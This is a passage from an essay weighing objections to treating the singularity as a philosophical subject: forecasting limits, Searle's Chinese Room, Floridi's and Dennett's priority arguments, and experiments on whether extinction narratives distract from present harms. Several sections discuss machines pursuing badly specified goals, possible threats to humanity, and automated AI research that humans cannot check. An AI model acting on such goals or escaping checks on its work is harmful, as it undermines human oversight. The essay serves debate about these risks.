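But engineers have often been poor forecasters too. Conitzer points out that most AI researchers dismissed the work that became deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, until a few persistent people made it succeed. He thought that predicting AI accurately to the end of the century was "humanly impossible". The same number of years before 2016, Alan Turing had not yet published his 1936 paper, which laid the theoretical foundation for computer science.

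Experts can also make mistakes in reasoning from their evidence to a forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive. He then told people to relax, because they would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, quotes a reply from Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study. Sotala wrote that if nobody can predict the date, nobody should be confident that it is far away either.

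The same article distinguishes when human-level AI will arrive from how quickly superintelligence will follow, two forecasts that critics of Bostrom had conflated. Bostrom expected human-level AI to take longer than the surveyed experts did, but thought superintelligence would probably follow quickly. People can notice such distinctions without a philosophy degree, though philosophers are trained to do so.

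Bringsjord and Govindarajulu take a mixed position in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI. They write that the Good–Chalmers argument appears to be formally valid, but that whether its premises are true is a question "far beyond the scope of this entry". They say this only about their own entry and don't advise other philosophers to avoid the question. They call the idea of one class of machines creating a more powerful class "ripe for philosophical analysis", and then make the objection about automata discussed earlier. At the end, they write that whether AI will match and exceed human cognition is "also a question for philosophers".

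The first of their two reasons is that the research needed to build such machines must include philosophy, for example to provide formal ways of representing beliefs and desires. This was more convincing before the models of 2026, which learned from data without anyone first writing down a logic of belief.

The second reason is that philosophers might be able to answer the question now. An argument can sometimes make a forecast unnecessary. Nobody needs to predict whether someone will square the circle with a ruler and compass, because Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it can't be done. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mention three arguments that, if sound, would similarly show that AI can't produce machines with the mental powers of people:

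- J. R. Lucas relied on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and Lucas thought a human could see that the statement is true. But a person can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a very complicated system. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that Lucas's argument has not proved compelling, but they leave open whether Roger Penrose's later version succeeds.
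- Hubert Dreyfus argued that human expertise doesn't consist of following explicit rules, so AI that works by such rules will never have it. Even if Dreyfus was right, this doesn't rule out systems that learn from examples, as the leading ones now do.
- John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding. If so, computers may lack minds, but they could still outperform people.

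A sound proof that a singularity is impossible would settle whether one will occur, whatever the data showed, so the question is not purely empirical. But none of these arguments provides such a proof.

### Are the terms too unclear?

The second objection is that nobody can answer the question because its terms have no clear meaning. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) raised this objection after a talk by Chalmers. In the discussion, the blogger had told Chalmers that intelligence is hard to define and even harder to measure. Chalmers replied that his argument needed only a quantity G, which he linked to a set of cognitive abilities by a mathematical function. The blogger objected that Chalmers had not specified the quantity, the abilities or the function.

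That was a reasonable criticism of the talk, but Chalmers supplied these details in the paper he published the following year, with programming ability as one candidate for G. The argument is now specific enough that it could be false. A critic can ask whether better programmers really do build proportionately better programmers, which is an empirical question rather than a verbal one.

Other critics thought Chalmers's account of intelligence left something out. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield emphasised understanding, Francis Heylighen emphasised the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasised culture. Chalmers answered that a critic can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" and run the same argument. He added that engineers could give an AI system a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems. These replies show that the argument doesn't depend on a single definition.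 But the argument needs separate evidence for each new term, because a capacity for understanding might not amplify itself even if programming ability does.

Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. This seems right for the purpose, because if machines far surpassed people at science as people judge it, the result would matter enormously, even if the measure missed some other kind of intelligence.

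Unclear terms can have clear cases. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but a truckload is one. Similarly, an AI system that did a century's worth of science in a week would count as an intelligence explosion on almost any definition.

The objection is stronger against the demand for a single yes-or-no answer. Under the definitions of Hutter and of Chan and colleagues, the same future can count as an explosion in one sense and not in another. Until a forecaster chooses a definition, a probability for "the singularity" means very little. But this is a reason to ask more precise questions, and philosophers have as good a claim as anyone to the task of clarifying them.

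### Searle and machines without minds

The third reason for dismissing the subject comes from Searle's view that computers have no minds. Searle applied it to superintelligence in the New York Review of Books in October 2014, in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Luciano Floridi. His argument has roughly this form:

1. A machine that set out to destroy humanity would need real motives.
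2. Nothing can have real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So no computer will set out to destroy humanity.

The third premise relies on Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle imagines that he sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He looks up the characters in a rulebook and sends back the characters it prescribes. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands none of the conversation. Since a computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, he concludes that it understands nothing either.

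Searle allowed that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. He also accepted that for many purposes only a machine's behaviour matters. If a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he thought malice was different, because without consciousness there is "no possibility of its being real".

The best reply is that Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, wrote that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Bostrom had said in the book that his definition of superintelligence assumes nothing about consciousness, and MIRI notes that Searle didn't mention this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the worry is "the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a goal that people have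 specified badly. A small example is the faulty trading software that lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, although it had no motives.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu make the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pointing out that a chess computer isn't conscious doesn't help a player who loses to it, and the same argument wouldn't help people whom a machine was killing. Bringsjord rejects Searle's reason for dismissing Bostrom's forecast even though he thinks a singularity is impossible.

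Searle also wrote that such machines would have "literally speaking, no intelligence". Because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, this claim does not rule out an intelligence explosion and affects only what people should call it.

A defender of Searle could answer that nothing can equal human performance without being conscious. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out. But Searle can't easily make this claim himself, because his Chinese Room thought experiment assumes that the room can give answers as good as a native speaker's although nobody in it understands them. In *What your computer still can't know*, Pietarinen defends Searle against Bringsjord in another way, by arguing that Turing machines cannot compute a certain kind of information. That is a claim about what machines can do, so it would need testing against their current performance.

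GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), an essay by the philosopher Alva Noë, is more openly dismissive. Noë called the singularity "science fiction" and "an Artificial Problem", because engineers had not yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba. He argued that the intelligence people saw in chess programs and voice assistants belonged to the humans who made them. This may be right about who deserves the credit, but it doesn't predict what machines will be able to do. If a machine designed its own successor, a critic could still credit the humans who designed the first machine, but that wouldn't make the successor any less capable.

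### What would follow if it happened

Noë set the singularity aside as a fantasy, then asked a philosophical question about it. Bostrom wants superintelligent machines to have human values. Noë argues that if machines can't have values, Bostrom's proposal only means that people should build safe appliances. If machines can have values, they are persons, and proposing to impose values on them amounts to advocating slavery. Noë reaches this second conclusion too quickly. Parents teach their children values without enslaving them, and a machine could pursue a goal in Russell's sense without being a person. But the essay shows that someone can reject the forecast and still find its consequences worth discussing.

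Some of these consequences depend on questions that no experiment is likely to answer soon. For example, Kurzweil forecasts that people will merge with machines, and it matters to those people whether they would survive the process. As Awret explains, Chalmers found arguments on both sides of the question of whether people can survive as software. If a machine scans a brain, destroys it and runs a copy, the copy seems to be someone else. But if a surgeon replaces the brain's cells one at a time with electronic parts, the person seems to survive throughout. Chalmers was not sure which conclusion was right.

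Researchers find such questions uncomfortable. At a workshop in Phoenix, the physicist Max Tegmark asked a panel that included Conitzer whether they would want an AI assistant to be conscious, and nobody answered. Bostrom has suggested that philosophers postpone some of their "eternal questions" and concentrate on getting humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence. Conitzer wasn't sure that people could avoid those questions while doing so.

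An old dispute about reason and values supports his doubt. Chalmers distinguishes two views. On the first, which he associates with David Hume, a system's values are largely independent of its intelligence. On the second, which he associates with Immanuel Kant, a rational system can revise its values by reasoning. Awret reports that most AI researchers, and Chalmers himself, lean towards Hume. If they are right, a machine designed to build successors could keep that aim however intelligent it became. If Kant was right, it might abandon that aim through reasoning. Chalmers considered unwillingness the most likely obstacle to a singularity, so the answer affects how likely a singularity is as well as what its consequences would be.

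## Whether the singularity distracts from more urgent questions

Someone can accept that a singularity is a fit subject for philosophers and still think they should spend their time on something else. This argument about priorities has three premises:

1. A singularity is very improbable.
2. Attention is scarce.
3. Thinking about a singularity crowds out harms that people already suffer.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If rapid self-improvement were likely within a few years, thinking about it would not be a distraction, even if it left less time for other problems.

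### Floridi's two churches

Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher of information at Oxford, made the best-known version of the argument in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015). He divides the debate into two "churches". *Singularitarians* believe that superintelligence will probably appear in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent this or make sure it is benign. *AItheists*, such as John Searle, believe that computers can never think, so there is nothing to worry about.

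Floridi rejects both views. He considers true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody knows how to begin building it. He also thinks the AItheists overreact, because machines that don't think are already changing how people work, make friends and understand themselves, and he thinks philosophers should study these changes.

Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, calls belief in a singularity "teapotism", after Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, which nobody can disprove and nobody has any reason to believe in. He argues against the Singularitarians that mere possibility is no reason to act. For example, a person who already feels unwell could be ill tomorrow, and an unknown relative could have just left them $10 million, but only the illness is worth planning for.

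He also calls the subject "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich countries. The 2022 article points out that 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water. He would rather people worked on making AI environmentally friendly, sharing the gains from automation, and keeping AI's predictions from undermining people's freedom.

It would be fairer to compare the singularity with other questions the same people could study than with access to drinking water. A philosopher who stops writing about superintelligence doesn't start working on water supply. If the need for drinking water were a reason not to write about superintelligence, it would also be a reason not to write about online friendship.

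Floridi's account of AI also has a gap. He says today's machines have zero intelligence but perform more and more tasks better than people do. But their abilities are what matter here, as in the replies to Searle. Floridi himself compares AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, to a pair of knives that sharpen each other. If machines can also do AI research without intelligence in his sense, his account leaves room for an intelligence explosion.

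### Dennett's clueless machines

Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, also thought alarm about the singularity drew attention away from the nearer danger that people would hand over control of their lives to machines that can't think. Each step makes sense at the time. People don't do long sums by hand when a calculator is faster, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a malpractice suit.

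Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people remember what the machines can't do and keep their own skills. He expected both to be difficult. People have credited programs with too much understanding since Eliza, a simple early chatbot, and they already depend so heavily on the internet that he thought a crash could destroy society within days.

Dennett's danger requires no scientific breakthrough, so it is harder to dismiss than a singularity. But the two concerns overlap. A company could also reach fully automated AI research by gradually delegating work to machines, starting with the code, then the experiments, and finally the choice of what to try. AI companies have already taken some of these steps. If the machines become more competent, their cluelessness will be less of a worry, but people will have more reason to fear that nobody can check their work.

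### Ideology and corporate interest

More recent critics look at who talks about a singularity and why. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) traces such talk to science fiction, religious longing and the technology industry's habitual overpromising. He argues that vague concepts leave room for unfounded claims that serve the industry. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres place belief in a singularity within a "bundle" of seven related ideologies, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) explain in *AI going rogue?* These include transhumanism, which seeks to improve people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

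Neither the origins of a forecast nor the profits of the people who repeat it make it false. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take evidence on trust, as they do with the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report. But critics still have to address the arguments, and Grba does this unevenly. He claims that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise, although *Superintelligence* devotes about thirty pages to possible routes.

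Bareis and colleagues reviewed the academic literature more systematically. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They found 233 results and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each one. Many of these papers assumed without evidence that machines would become conscious, or calculated probabilities that made guesses look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that existential risk scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the present ones, than to futures policymakers should prioritise.

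This is a fair criticism of many of the papers, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is implausible. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss part of the debate, and suspect that critics publish elsewhere. Many people who study AI progress also publish elsewhere. Whitfill and Wu, for example, study compute bottlenecks, which are the kind of material limit that the review found missing from the papers.

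The review also defends the second premise. Bareis and colleagues argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention given to one possible future is unavailable for something else. That is true, but it doesn't show which topics get less attention as a result. Someone who reads an article about superintelligence might otherwise have read about biased software or about football.

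### When a small chance is worth studying

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with today's risks. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. Price suggests a stricter standard for a technology that might threaten everyone. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million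 flights, and he treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. People who want to set the worry aside therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it.

An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is reasonable, but it makes his case depend on those estimates, which Floridi would reject. Price's rule shows that sceptics need to be extremely confident before dismissing a singularity, but not that a singularity is probable enough to study.

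A 1% chance of affecting all eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to a certainty of affecting 80 million. But studying such an event is useful only if people can learn something that improves the outcome. A sceptic could accept the 1% estimate and still doubt that philosophers writing today can help.

Vincent Müller, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* in early 2026, takes a middle position. Superintelligence is one of the entry's ten main debates, alongside subjects such as privacy, bias and responsibility. Müller concedes that superintelligence may seem more central to people in rich, peaceful societies, and notes that Floridi and others tried to stop the discussion. But he thinks that even philosophers with compelling reasons to reject the argument should admit they might be wrong, so the discussion can be worthwhile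 even if the probability of an existential catastrophe is very low.

Müller also warns that the debate often relies on "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a smaller but secure one. He sees harm in both too much caution and too little. He is less convincing when he writes that it doesn't really matter whether the event comes in 3 years or 3,000. The timing matters a great deal for setting priorities, because a problem 3,000 years away can wait for people who know more.

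Some work is relevant to both present harms and a possible singularity. Price points out that governments have to regulate present and future risks together, and that decisions made now may limit later choices. Measurements of how often AI agents finish a task without help are useful both to economists who study jobs and to people who worry about an intelligence explosion. But a better theory of hyperbolic growth, for example, won't help someone denied a loan because of a biased program.

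### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

The third premise is empirical, but people on both sides have often asserted their views without testing them. In January 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis, concluded that the premise lacked empirical support. A few months later, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a direct test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

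They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited Americans and Britons in equal numbers. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

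The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the third premise were right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. These were the effects:

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeated in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
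| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, the only result that points towards distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

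This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or job losses. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as refuted. Hoes is more careful and says only, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

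Her caution is justified. Participants answered right after a single short exposure, so their answers can't show the effect of years of news coverage. They could also express more concern about one risk without expressing less about another, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with a full calendar has to take money or time from one subject to give more to another. The experiments did not study funders or legislators as such, or measure how researchers choose their subjects.

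The evidence from policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers. Neither case shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

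Such warnings may not hold much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They found that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, the singularity does little to distract the public from more urgent questions, though it may still distract researchers and donors.

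### The first premise in 2026

Floridi and Dennett made their case in 2015, when it was much easier to call human-level AI a fantasy. Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the top medal in a well-known Turing test competition by July 2018, but none did. In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he wrote that programs still used tricks from the 1960s and failed the test, and he criticised experts for saying "not yet" instead of "never".

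He called true AI implausible mainly because nobody understood the brain well enough to know where to start. This argument, like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, is much weaker now that machine learning has produced capable systems without that understanding.

Floridi also asked for evidence from computer science that superintelligence was even remotely plausible. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is the kind of evidence he wanted, though it doesn't show that a singularity is likely. He also warned that growth can level off, citing a joke from *The Economist* that extrapolated the growth of farmed turkeys until they dwarfed the planet. That objection is still a reason to doubt how far AI progress will go, but it doesn't justify the comparison to a teapot in space.

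People still both underestimate and overestimate future progress in AI. Müller writes that most predictions of the past five years were too low, but he also recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists within five years, which didn't happen. Given this record, a sceptic can reasonably consider a singularity unlikely, but can hardly claim the near certainty that the argument about priorities requires.
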